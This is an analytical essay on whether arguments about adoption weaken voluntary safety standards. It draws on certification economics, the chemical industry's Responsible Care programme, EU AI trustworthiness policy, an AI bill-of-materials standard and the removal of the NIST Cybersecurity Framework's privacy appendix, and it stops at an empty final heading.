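# When safety standards are sold as adoption enablers, what happens to their content

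## What adoption-enabling standards are and how their content can be compared

A voluntary technology standard is a published set of requirements or practices that no law obliges an organisation to follow. It may cover, for example, how to test a product or how to look after personal data. Specialists often reserve the word "standard" for documents that a recognised body has approved by consensus. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes those documents from the voluntary guidelines that government agencies write themselves. Below, the term has its wider sense, which also includes frameworks, codes and sets of principles.

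Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard, so its sponsors have to argue for it, and very often they argue that it will increase adoption. They say that trust will lead more people to use the technology, or that a lighter text will lead more organisations to follow the standard. An *adoption argument* justifies a standard, or a change to one, by the adoption or uptake it will bring. An adoption-enabling standard is one whose sponsors rely on such an argument. For example, NIST's information technology laboratory aims to "strengthen trust in AI, accelerate its adoption" and extend American dominance in the field by providing measurement science, testing, guidance and standards. The question is whether such arguments change the requirements, and in particular whether they push the text towards getting systems into use and away from addressing harms that are rare or very large.

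### How a voluntary standard is made

The most formal way to create a standard is through the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Under the current edition of their joint directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), whoever proposes a new standard, often a national standards body, must make "a substantial case for the market relevance" of the proposal. The proposer may include an estimate of how many copies the standard will sell, to indicate how widely people will use it. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the proposal, and at least four or five of them must promise experts, who then write a working draft.

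A committee draft then goes to the member countries for at least eight weeks of comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. It keeps redrafting until its chair judges that there is consensus, which means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on matters of substance from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee must hear a determined objector and try to resolve the objection, but the objector has no veto. The draft then goes to a twelve-week vote and passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If technical changes follow, a final draft usually goes to a six-week vote, after which nobody may alter the technical content. The committee reviews a first edition within five years and then confirms, revises or withdraws it.

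A European standard begins when the European Commission sends the standards bodies a request that names the legal provisions the standard should support and sets target dates (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it can claim a presumption that it meets the matching legal requirements. This presumption is one form of *legal backing*, where a law makes a voluntary text binding or gives those who follow it a legal advantage.

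Government agencies can also write the first draft of a standard. In its "Zero Drafts" pilot, NIST picks a topic with public input, releases a concept paper, develops it into a draft, revises the draft after comments and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The pilot reached the draft stage in July 2026 with a text on public documentation for AI models and datasets. NIST expects such texts to change again once a standards body takes them up.

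A standard's *drafting history* consists of its drafts, the comments on them, and the recorded reasons for changes. Some rules help produce a good drafting history. For example, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) requires the developers it accredits to tell each objector in writing what was done about the objection and why. But an agency that publishes its own framework does not work under ANSI's rules or the ISO/IEC directives, and it may release two drafts with little explanation of the differences.

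### Two things that people call adoption

*Adoption of the technology* means that people and organisations start to use the product or system that the standard is about. *Uptake of the standard* means that organisations choose to follow the standard. NIST uses the one word for both, speaking of the adoption of AI agents in manufacturing and also of the adoption of science-based standards. (In the ISO/IEC directives the word has yet another sense, the process of turning another organisation's published document into an international standard.)

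A standard for software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first could require two years of hospital trials. Patients may well trust the few products that pass, and hospitals may buy them, but most software firms would avoid the standard. If the trials took only an afternoon, most firms would adopt the standard, but patients would have little reason to trust their products. A survey showing that people want proof of safety before they use AI is therefore not evidence that a less demanding standard is better, and if anything it supports a strict one.

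Each additional organisation that follows a decent standard lowers the risk somewhere, whereas each additional user of the technology adds exposure that the standard has to offset. So a sponsor who says that a change "will increase adoption" has not said whether it will make anyone safer.

### The harms and requirements at issue

A *severe risk* is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. One example is a fault in control software that could black out a whole country in winter.

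A *long-tail risk* is the chance of a rare event that accounts for much of the total expected harm. Suppose a payment system makes small errors costing £200,000 a year and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a collapse costing £1 billion. The expected cost of the collapse is £1 million a year, five-sixths of the total. Yet there is about a 99% chance that ten years of the operator's records would contain only small errors.

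*Third-party harm* falls on people who neither make nor buy the technology, such as a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot. The categories overlap. The winter blackout is both a severe harm and a third-party harm for a household that never bought the grid software.

A *deployment-readiness requirement*, by contrast, helps an organisation put a system into ordinary use. Examples include naming the manager who answers for a customer-service chatbot and keeping records of its conversations. Such requirements can also protect people. Bisconti and Galisai point out that incidents and near misses with AI often come to light only when somebody analyses the logs. Adding a page on record-keeping therefore doesn't mean that a standard has weakened its coverage of severe harm. To find that out, one would have to compare its pages on severe harm before and after the change.

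### Four questions, and how to compare two drafts

The comparison of the nine cases below covers the sponsors' adoption argument, the content of the drafts, what changed, and any recorded reason for the change. A case supports the idea that adoption arguments shift content if requirements on severe, long-tail or third-party harm shrank, either outright or relative to deployment-readiness requirements, and the record links this to adoption or uptake. A case counts against the idea if the sponsors made an adoption argument but those requirements held steady or grew, or if the record clearly points to another cause. A case is undecided if the drafts or the reasons are missing.

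The presence of an adoption argument proves very little about a standard's content. Every proposal under the ISO/IEC directives has to argue for market relevance, so both strict and weak international standards have something close to an adoption argument. Recorded reasons also need some caution, because drafters write them and may prefer reasons that sound good.

A standard's scope, strictness and detail can each change independently. *Scope* is which organisations, systems and harms the text covers. *Strictness* is how much it demands of those who follow it. *Detail* is how closely it specifies those demands. In political science, *The Concept of Legalization* (2003) similarly treats obligation (whether a rule binds) and precision (whether it unambiguously defines the required conduct) as distinct dimensions of international law.

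In formal standards strictness sits largely in the verbs. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, as Bisconti and Galisai set out. In a voluntary standard even "shall" binds only those who have chosen to follow it, but they cannot skip the clause and still claim to comply. Here is an invented requirement for a delivery robot, in two lines, with three ways of revising it:

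| Version | Wording | Words | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before release, the operator shall test the system for faults that could injure users or bystanders, including, for example, faults in its sensors, brakes or software.<br>The operator shall not release the system until it has corrected every such fault that the tests have found. | 45 | – |
| A | Before release, the operator shall test the system for faults that could injure users or bystanders and correct every one found. | 21 | Less detail, same duty |
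| B | As version A, with "should" in place of "shall" | 21 | Less strict |
| C | As version A, without "or bystanders" | 19 | Narrower scope |

Page counts are a poor guide to whether a standard has become weaker. Version A cuts more than half the words, but the operator still has to do everything it had to do before. Version B is as long as A but turns the duty into advice. Version C is only two words shorter than A, yet it no longer covers third-party harm.

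Lost detail can still matter, since an operator who reads version A may not think of the brakes. But *Circular No. A-119, Revised*, the US government's instructions to its agencies on using standards, warns that a standard's wording "may contain too much detail as well as too little".

### What else could explain a change

If a clause on severe harm disappears between two drafts while the sponsors are talking about adoption, the drafters could have removed it for several other reasons.

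A standard may omit a harm because its mandate never covered it. A European committee works from a mandate issued by the Commission, and if the mandate leaves a topic out, the drafters did not cut it to please adopters. Comparing the final text with the original mandate usually shows whether the omission began there. But an adoption argument may also have shaped the mandate, and the committee's drafts will not show that.

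There may have been no way to measure compliance. Bisconti and Galisai describe methods for evaluating AI as immature, because the same model can give different outputs to the same input and small shifts in the data can cause large drops in performance. A standard needs tests that independent laboratories can run with similar results. NIST sorts topics by how ready they are for standardisation. It considers terminology, test methods and security ready, while conformity assessment and evaluation datasets need more scientific work first, and interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs) needs foundational research. Rare harms are presumably among the hardest to test for, because an ordinary test run will seldom produce one. If measurement was the obstacle, the drafters would probably keep a general duty to look for the harm and add the threshold in a later revision, once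 a method exists.

A change of government can shift an agency's priorities between drafts, and the new ministers may be responsible for both the adoption language and the removal of a clause. NIST, for example, openly aligns its work with the president's science and technology agenda. Dates help separate the effect of the adoption argument from that of the new government. If the same agency made the same argument under the previous government and kept the clause, the argument alone doesn't explain the removal.

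Committee membership can also affect a standard's content, because companies can oppose a clause that would cost them money, regardless of its expected effect on adoption. ANSI's traditional test of balance for safety-related standards is that no single interest category makes up more than a third of the voting group. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports concern that several American model providers had disproportionate influence on the final text of a European AI code. Evidence of such influence could come from attendance lists and signed comments.

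Editors also shorten things. ANSI has a useful test for telling editorial changes from substantive ones. A change is substantive if it "directly and materially affects the use of the standard", for example by swapping "shall" for "should" or by adding, deleting or revising a requirement. By that test, version A above is ordinary editing and the other two versions are substantive changes.

### The defence from uptake

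Even where an adoption argument did soften a standard, the softening may have been right, because a voluntary standard protects people only if organisations follow it. Roughly, the protection it gives is *n* × *r*, where *n* is the number of organisations that follow it and *r* is the harm each avoids by doing so. If 100 firms each have an expected harm of 100 units, a strict standard that removes 80 units per firm and has 10 followers prevents 800 units of harm. A lighter one that removes only 30 units per firm but has 60 followers prevents 1,800. The strict standard would need 23 followers to prevent more.

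Research on voluntary environmental programmes gives this defence some support. *Government Clubs*, by Coglianese and Nash, examines programmes that the US Environmental Protection Agency runs for businesses, and starts from the same tension between attracting members and upholding standards. Programmes that offered greater rewards tended to set more demanding conditions for membership. According to the study, the rewards were generally too small to make up for the extra demands, and participation in such programmes is likely to stay relatively low. This is fairly strong evidence that demands put organisations off, because the more demanding programmes also offered more. However, it comes from environmental policy, and the numbers for AI or cybersecurity could be quite different.

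The formula also shows where the defence can fail. The number *n* should count only organisations that do what the text requires, not all those that sign up. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 programmes worldwide, concludes that weak monitoring and enforcement let firms shirk their obligations even under strict standards. The value of *r* also depends on the type of harm, since a light text may remove much everyday harm but no severe harm. If the clause on severe harm has been cut, even sixty followers produce no reduction in that harm. The economic model of certification covers whether a standard-setter has an incentive to make that cut. For reasons like these, *Circular No. A-119* has agencies consider the level of protection a standard provides separately from how widely it is used.

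A defender of the less demanding standard could reply that the missing clause may be restored in a later edition, since organisations that already follow a standard might accept stricter requirements they would have refused at first. Several of the standards discussed below have been revised, so this claim can be checked against their later editions.

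## Why writing a standard for adopters could leave out rare, severe harms

Whether a sponsor has a reason to leave out a clause on severe harm depends largely on whom it has to persuade. The organisations that decide whether to use a technology will want a standard that prevents disasters if they would suffer from them too, but they may not care much if the victims would be other people. An economic model of certification makes this more precise, although it was not developed to study safety.

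### Lerner and Tirole's model of certification

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, start with somebody who has an idea to sell, whom they call the sponsor. It could be a company that wants other firms to build on its wireless technology. Those firms, the users, can't tell how good the technology is and have little reason to take the sponsor's word for it. The sponsor therefore goes to a certifier, such as a standards body, and the model has three stages:

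1. The sponsor chooses a certifier. Friendly certifiers give a lot of weight to the sponsor's interests, while tough ones care mostly about users.
2. The certifier studies the technology and decides whether to endorse it. It may also demand changes to the technology or its price.
3. The users decide whether to adopt.

A tough certifier is more likely to reject a sponsor's standard, but users trust its endorsement more. The sponsor can also attract users with concessions, such as a promise to license its patents for free, but these reduce its profit.

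Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, model how a certifier decides whether to endorse a technology. A user's benefit from adopting is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is the technology's publicly known appeal, *b* is hidden quality that only the certifier can discover, and *c* is the value of the sponsor's concessions. The certifier endorses the technology if *a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the sponsor's profit and *α* is the weight the certifier gives it. So a friendly certifier (one with a high *α*) will endorse some technologies that are bad for users. Users know this, and adopt only if the average technology this certifier would endorse leaves them no worse off.

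As an invented example, suppose *b* is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and +10, and a weak technology has a known appeal of −6. Without concessions, users adopt only if the average *b* among endorsed technologies is at least 6. The sponsor therefore needs a certifier that rejects everything below 2, which leaves a 40% chance of an endorsement. Now suppose the sponsor can make a concession that is worth 2 to users and costs a quarter of its profit. The average *b* then has to be only 4, so the sponsor can use a certifier that accepts anything above −2, and the chance of an endorsement rises to 60%. The sponsor makes the concession because its expected profit rises from 40% of the full amount to 45% (0.6 × 0.75).

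A more attractive technology, with a known appeal of −1, has a 90% chance of endorsement without a concession. The same concession would make endorsement certain but leave the sponsor with only 75% of its full profit, so the sponsor refuses. Lerner and Tirole find the same pattern generally, with sponsors of more attractive standards choosing friendlier certifiers and conceding less. In the basic model, the sponsor does best by giving users just enough to get them to adopt, so that after an endorsement they expect exactly to break even.

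Chiao and colleagues checked the model's predictions against nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from 0 to 4, giving one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by majority vote and dating from after 1995. Friendlier bodies tended to require fewer concessions (a correlation of −0.53). For example, bodies that insisted on royalty-free licences averaged 0.6, against 1.6 for the rest. This is decent evidence for the model's trade-off, but the concessions were all rules about patents and disputes, not safety.

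The model fits safety standards imperfectly. It assumes that certifiers of every degree of friendliness exist and that the sponsor applies only once. Chiao and colleagues show that if there are only a few certifiers, a friendly one may have to demand more concessions than a tough one, because users would not otherwise believe its endorsement. An agency that publishes its own framework is also both sponsor and certifier. It earns no royalties, though it may well count adoption as success.

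In Lerner and Tirole's model, the certifier weighs only the users' benefit and the sponsor's profit, which is the biggest gap when it comes to severe harm. They extend the model to several categories of users, but a family living downwind of a chemical plant doesn't belong to any of them. They also conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, but presumably that no longer holds once outsiders can get hurt.

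### An example with outsiders

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 organisations adopt a technology. Ordinary failures cost the adopters an expected $500,000 a year. There is also a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost outsiders $10 billion, an expected cost of $1 million a year. A reliability requirement would prevent the ordinary failures, and a disaster requirement would prevent the disaster. Complying with either one would cost the adopters $200,000 a year in total.

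| Requirement | Expected harm prevented per year | Who would suffer the harm | Net effect on adopters | Net effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | $500,000 | Adopters | +$300,000 | +$300,000 |
| Disaster | $1,000,000 | Outsiders | −$200,000 | +$800,000 |

A sponsor who writes the standard only for adopters will include the reliability requirement and leave out the disaster requirement, even though the disaster requirement would do more than twice as much good.

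The adopters leave out the requirement in this example because the disaster would harm other people, not because it is rare. If the same disaster fell on the adopters, they would gain $800,000 a year from preventing it and would want the requirement. But rarity can make the omission more likely, because the adopters' own records, like those of the payment operator described earlier, will probably contain no sign of the danger. Making the responsible firm pay for the damage may not help much. A firm with assets of $50 million could pay only 0.5% of the bill, so its expected payment would be $5,000 a year.

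The sponsor could still include both requirements and have a standard worth following, since the average adopter would save $500 a year and spend $400. But a rival standard with only the reliability requirement would leave that adopter $300 better off instead of $100, and some adopters with fewer ordinary failures than average would lose money on the stricter one. Seeking adopters therefore gives the sponsor a reason to drop the disaster requirement, but doesn't force the sponsor to.

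### When a disaster would also hurt the industry

A disaster may also destroy trust in every firm that uses the technology, including firms that had no part in it. In the example, a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of losing $2 billion in profits costs adopters as a group an average of $200,000 a year, the same as the disaster requirement. If they would lose more than $2 billion, a sponsor who cares only about adopters has a reason to include the requirement.

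Losses on that scale do happen. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* cites an estimate that makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion in market value after somebody fatally tampered with packages of the painkiller Tylenol. It also reports that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company that made the recall. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry safety body, said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

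Barnett and King examined the US chemical industry over a period that included both a major crisis and the creation of a self-regulatory programme. The harm that one firm's accident did to other firms increased after the crisis and decreased after the programme began. This fits the idea that a shared reputation gives firms a reason to regulate themselves. However, this finding concerns how far the damage spreads between firms, and the spread could shrink without any plant becoming safer.

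The profits at stake need not rise with the harm. An industry that would lose $1.5 billion of profits would gain nothing by adding the disaster requirement, whether the damage to outsiders was $10 billion or $100 billion. The pressure may also come late. Nash, who co-wrote *Government Clubs*, finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust or see as inherently unsafe. An industry with a new technology that people like may therefore have no such code until after its first disaster.

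Even above the threshold, firms have a free-rider problem. Suppose a disaster would cost the 1,000 firms $3 billion, or $3 million each. If every firm complies, each one spends $200 a year and avoids an expected loss of $300. But one firm's compliance removes only a thousandth of the risk, which saves that firm 30 cents a year, so it does better by leaving compliance to the other 999. A voluntary standard can include the disaster requirement and still fail, because firms may sign up for the reputation and skip the work.

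Theory leaves open how bad this problem is. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Ory and Yu, 2016) models firms that share a brand name. It finds that sharing the name invites free-riding but can also give firms a stronger incentive to invest in quality than they would have alone, for instance where quality control is the main concern and the group starts with a low reputation.

### Responsible Care, a code without sanctions

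The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, a decade in which a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. They add that the public, apart from those who lived near a plant, didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The association required all its members to take part in the programme, whose stated purposes were to improve their environmental and safety performance and thereby improve the industry's image.

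The programme's codes did address severe harm, as the shared-reputation argument would predict. Two of the six covered process safety and emergency response, and together the six listed more than 100 management practices. But they didn't say what results those practices had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing waste reduction but let each company decide how much, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

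To see whether the programme changed behaviour, King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that facilities must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, weighting 246 chemicals by toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members of the programme, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

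Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but this analysis could only detect changes in firms that joined or left during the period. So there is fairly good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it.

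Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990, though not among members. King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme drew outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate what the programme achieved.

King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because accidents are too rare to indicate much about how a firm is performing. Their results therefore cover only routine pollution, and we can't tell from them whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely. The companies and the public would have had much the same difficulty judging a firm by its accidents, which makes it easier for a firm to neglect a requirement on rare harms without anyone noticing.

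King and Lenox explain the disappointing results partly by what the firms were trying to protect. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish, so they have to stop overfishing. A chemical firm's pollution hurts other chemical firms only through their shared reputation, which a trade association can protect by working on public perception instead of reducing pollution. Later findings were more favourable. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduce toxic waste, and that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern.

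The nuclear industry is a more encouraging comparison for severe harm. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute dealt with fewer companies, those companies competed less on price, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A shared reputation may have been enough to get the companies to agree on safety rules, but the rules needed the threat of sanctions to work, which a purely voluntary standard lacks.

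### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk in EU policy

Sponsors of AI standards usually speak of trust, and a standard that made AI trustworthy would have to address harm to outsiders. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that EU policy replaced this demanding idea of trustworthiness with a narrower one.

Their argument begins with the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which describes lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". To increase uptake, the Commission wanted AI to be trustworthy. Its 2021 proposal for an AI Act explained what that meant largely in terms of acceptable risk, so that, in effect, a system was trustworthy if somebody had judged its risks acceptable. The proposal banned AI practices with "unacceptable" risks, required the risks remaining in high-risk systems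 to be "acceptable", and made those systems pass an assessment before they went on sale.

Developers would mostly assess their own systems, which they have a financial interest in selling. For many high-risk systems, the developer could choose between checking its own work and hiring an outside auditor. The proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and public authorities, but not for the people an AI system makes decisions about. Laux and colleagues focus on public services, where citizens often have no choice about whether AI is involved. They think trustworthiness requires continuing checks, communication and accountability, which a single assessment before release cannot provide. They also point out that people can have good reasons to distrust a system that experts have approved, especially if they belong to groups that have faced discrimination.

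The word "acceptable" doesn't specify whose losses count. In the example with 1,000 adopters, a developer who asks only what its customers would accept will find the system acceptable without the disaster requirement, but one who also counts outsiders' losses will not.

The argument is persuasive about the proposal's wording, but less so as evidence that the wish for adoption weakened the rules. Laux and colleagues note that the White Paper, which made the adoption argument at length, didn't use the notion of acceptable risk. That notion was already central to the 2019 guidelines from the Commission's expert group, which also demanded that AI be lawful, ethical and robust. If the adoption argument had brought in the narrower idea of acceptable risk, we would expect to find both in the White Paper. The 2021 proposal, a draft law, also combined an adoption argument with outright bans and mandatory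 requirements.

The proposal changed before it became law, and scholars read the final Act in different ways. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* is more favourable. It describes risk as the basis for "proxies of trustworthiness", such as the CE mark that high-risk systems must carry, with regulators overseeing the certification behind the mark. An acceptable risk is then one piece of evidence that a system deserves trust, which is a weaker claim than equating the two. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that the final Act still aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust, which supports part of the original complaint. Neither paper shows that lawmakers narrowed a requirement on severe harm to encourage adoption.

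### What the drafters of an AI bill of materials cut

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) is the best direct account of drafters cutting a standard to get organisations to follow it. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, who wrote the paper, helped write a standard for AI bills of materials. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. For an AI system, it covers the models and datasets, along with facts such as their origins, licences and known limitations. The working group began in 2021, involved more than 90 people, and released its text in April 2024 as part of SPDX 3.0, a standard for documenting software.

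One of their lessons for other drafters is "Prioritize Adoption Over Comprehensiveness", where adoption means uptake of the standard. Early drafts tried to record every detail of an AI system, and practitioners kept objecting that they didn't have the information. The group considered 103 candidate fields (a field is one item of information, such as a dataset's size), kept 36, and made only a handful compulsory. It kept a field only if the field was relevant, there was a way to represent it, and the group agreed that it was necessary.

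The drop from 103 to 36 overstates what was lost, since the group combined some items. It merged the separate histories of models and data into one field, for instance. But some of the cuts were substantive:

- **Bias.** Instead of listing every possible form of bias, the group created a single field for known bias, which captures only biases that somebody has already documented.
- **Configuration and deployment.** The group put off fields on how a system is set up and put into use, because the information was hard to capture. Practitioners whom the researchers interviewed had asked for both.

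The field for a safety risk assessment stayed in.

The group's reasons concern both uptake and measurement. Much of the information doesn't exist in accessible form, and even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the best-known image datasets, have incomplete information about their sources. A complete bill of materials for a self-driving car could run to several gigabytes. Rajbahadur and colleagues also point out that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, lack a complete model card, an earlier and longer format for describing AI models. A drafter who cared only about safety might have made many of the same cuts, because a field can't protect anyone if nobody can fill it in.

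The aim of uptake did change the content here, and the drafters openly recorded it. They mostly cut detail, and there is no sign that they singled out severe harm. But the bias field shows how a standard could neglect rare harms without anyone intending it. If developers only have to report problems that somebody has already documented, they can fill in the standard completely without looking for a failure that has never happened.

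Rajbahadur and colleagues intended some of the omissions to be temporary. They proposed configuration and deployment fields for version 3.1 and were also preparing fields on the identity and capabilities of AI agents.

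## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, 2013 to 2024

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide to managing the risk of cyberattacks. The agency first wrote it for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, whose failure could hurt many people outside the companies that run them. NIST published its drafts and the comments on them, and explained in writing why it dropped the most disputed part, an eight-page appendix on privacy.

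### Executive Order 13636

The framework began as a substitute for a law. In 2011 and 2012, Congress considered bills on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure but enacted none, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) recounts. In February 2013, President Obama instead issued *Executive Order 13636* (Federal Register, 2013), which gave NIST a year to produce a "prioritized, flexible, repeatable, performance-based, and cost-effective approach" to cyber risk, drawing on industry practice as far as possible.

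The order gave no agency new powers to regulate. Some sectors, such as electricity, already had binding rules, but elsewhere the framework could reduce risk only if companies chose to follow it. Uptake therefore became the obvious measure of success. The Department of Homeland Security had to set up a programme to support adoption and coordinate incentives to join it. Agencies had to report to the president every year on how many owners of the highest-risk infrastructure were taking part in the programme, and to what extent. According to InfoLawGroup's *Cybersecurity Effort Moves Forward* (2014), the incentives under consideration included federal grants, cybersecurity insurance and limits on liability.

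Companies also had reason to think the framework might become compulsory. The order required regulators to review the draft, decide whether their existing rules were sufficient and propose further action if they weren't. This gave companies a motive to keep strict requirements out, even ones that would not have deterred anyone from adopting a purely voluntary framework.

### The core, profiles and tiers

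The framework has three parts, which NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014), version 1.0, sets out as follows:

- **The core** is a list of outcomes under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A typical outcome is "Data-at-rest is protected". Beside each one, NIST lists existing standards that show how to achieve it.
- **A profile** is an organisation's selection from that list. A water company, for example, would write one profile of the outcomes it achieves now and another of those it wants to achieve, then plan how to close the gap.
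- **The tiers** describe how thoroughly an organisation manages cyber risk, from 1 (informal and reactive) to 4 (continually adapting to new threats).

The Cybersecurity Framework has no pass mark. Each organisation chooses its own target according to its business needs and risk tolerance. A company can use its profile to find that it is "overinvesting" in some outcome and move the money elsewhere. NIST later borrowed this structure for its AI framework.

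Much of this was already in NIST's *Discussion Draft of the Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework* (2013), released that August. The August core had more specific instructions. One instruction was to protect networks by separating them into segments where appropriate, which makes it harder for an intruder to move from an office computer to the controls of a plant. By October the corresponding line was "Network integrity is protected". Version 1.0 restored the mention of segregation. The October wording cut detail but kept the basic outcome, much like version A of the robot clause.

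### What Appendix B asked for

The order required the framework to include methods for protecting privacy and civil liberties. Cybersecurity can threaten both, because a company looking for intruders may read employees' messages or pass customers' details to the government along with evidence of an attack. NIST put its method in Appendix B, which grew from three pages in August to eight in the *Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework* of October 2013, partly because NIST added a column of references to existing standards.

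The October appendix went through the core function by function. Companies would first identify the personal information they handled, including data that merely passed through their systems. They would then check whether their policies provided for notice, consent, correction and redress, and whether they kept information only as long as necessary. When sharing news of an attack, they would limit personal data to what was needed to describe or stop it. Before shutting down a public communications system to contain an attack, they would consider the effect on people's civil liberties.

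These protections covered some harm to third parties, since a person whose messages cross a company's network may have no dealings with it. NIST based them on the Fair Information Practice Principles, a long-standing set of privacy rules that the order applied to federal agencies. Some commenters on the August draft had asked for the principles, according to JD Supra's *NIST Releases Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework*.

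### The letters of December 2013

NIST took comments on the October draft until 13 December and received 202 submissions containing nearly 2,500 comments. On the last day, five trade associations wrote in *Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework Comments* (2013) that the privacy appendix "threatens unnecessarily the prospects of Framework's adoption". They were the Direct Marketing Association, the National Retail Federation, the Electronic Retailing Association, NetChoice and the National Business Coalition on E-Commerce & Privacy.

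The associations also argued that NIST had exceeded its mandate, because the order called for privacy protection within the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and rules on consent or the accuracy of customer records went well beyond that. They further objected that the framework, though voluntary, could create legal liability for companies that claimed to follow it. If a company announced that it followed the framework but then kept inaccurate records, the Federal Trade Commission could in theory take action against it for misleading the public, even though no other law required the records to be accurate.

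Harriet Pearson, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, had already sent NIST a replacement. In *Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework Comments* (Pearson, 2013), she wrote that it came out of discussions with representatives of industries including carmaking, communications and financial services. She warned that a method that mapped privacy principles onto most of the framework "risks discouraging organizations from committing to use the Framework", and that including the Fair Information Practice Principles "would chill use".

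Pearson's substitute was about a page long. It dealt only with privacy problems that cybersecurity work creates, and mostly recommended processes rather than results. It also limited the information it covered to data that the law already protected in certain ways or that the company chose to include.

The trade associations attached their own version, which closely follows Pearson's but largely removes the word "privacy" from the practices. Under Pearson's version, a company would conduct a "privacy review" of its monitoring. The associations changed this to a review of how the company collected, used and stored data, which it could complete without asking whether anyone's privacy had suffered.

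### Why NIST removed the appendix

NIST announced its decision on 15 January 2014. Its *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014) explained that Appendix B had not attracted enough support. Many commenters worried that the appendix went beyond what companies generally agreed on and already did, and that it "might limit use of the Framework". NIST would use Pearson's alternative, with some additions from other comments.

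The result was section 3.5 of version 1.0, which takes up less than three pages. The treatment of network monitoring shows how the demands changed:

| Text | What companies would do about privacy when monitoring their networks |
|---|---|
| August 2013 draft | They "should" regularly evaluate their practices and use the least intrusive method |
| October 2013 draft | Evaluate procedures regularly, use minimally intrusive methods and be open about them |
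| Pearson's text, December 2013 | Have a process for reviewing the privacy effects of monitoring |
| Version 1.0, February 2014 | They "may" consider having such a process |

Version 1.0 replaced a recommendation to use unintrusive methods with permission to consider a review, which is a substantive change by ANSI's test. It also left out a line in the October core about protecting individuals' privacy and personal information, which the five associations had asked NIST to amend.

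NIST adapted Pearson's text. Version 1.0 refers to personal information in general, without Pearson's narrow definition, and lists principles such as consent, redress and collecting as little data as possible. But organisations only "may consider" how to apply these principles "in circumstances where such measures are appropriate". The firmest wording applies to government bodies that run infrastructure, which "should" have a process for complying with privacy law.

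There is good evidence that concern about uptake weakened this standard, because NIST recorded the concern at the time and the change followed. But there were other reasons. The order directed NIST to use industry practice as far as possible, and NIST's *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2013) reports disagreement at the November workshop over whether the appendix should set aspirations or stick to what companies already did. The trade associations' members also had a commercial interest in using customer data freely. Liability seems to have mattered too, since the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that companies worried about their position after a data breach.

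The prediction about uptake was also weak. Pearson had consulted several industries, but neither letter included an estimate of how many companies would stay away. NIST could instead have built privacy into the core, as many commenters wanted. Cate (2013), one of the appendix's sharpest critics, recommended this in *Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework Comments*. It might have satisfied those who found the appendix too separate from everyday security work, though probably not those who objected to its demands.

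### Did the appendix itself harm security?

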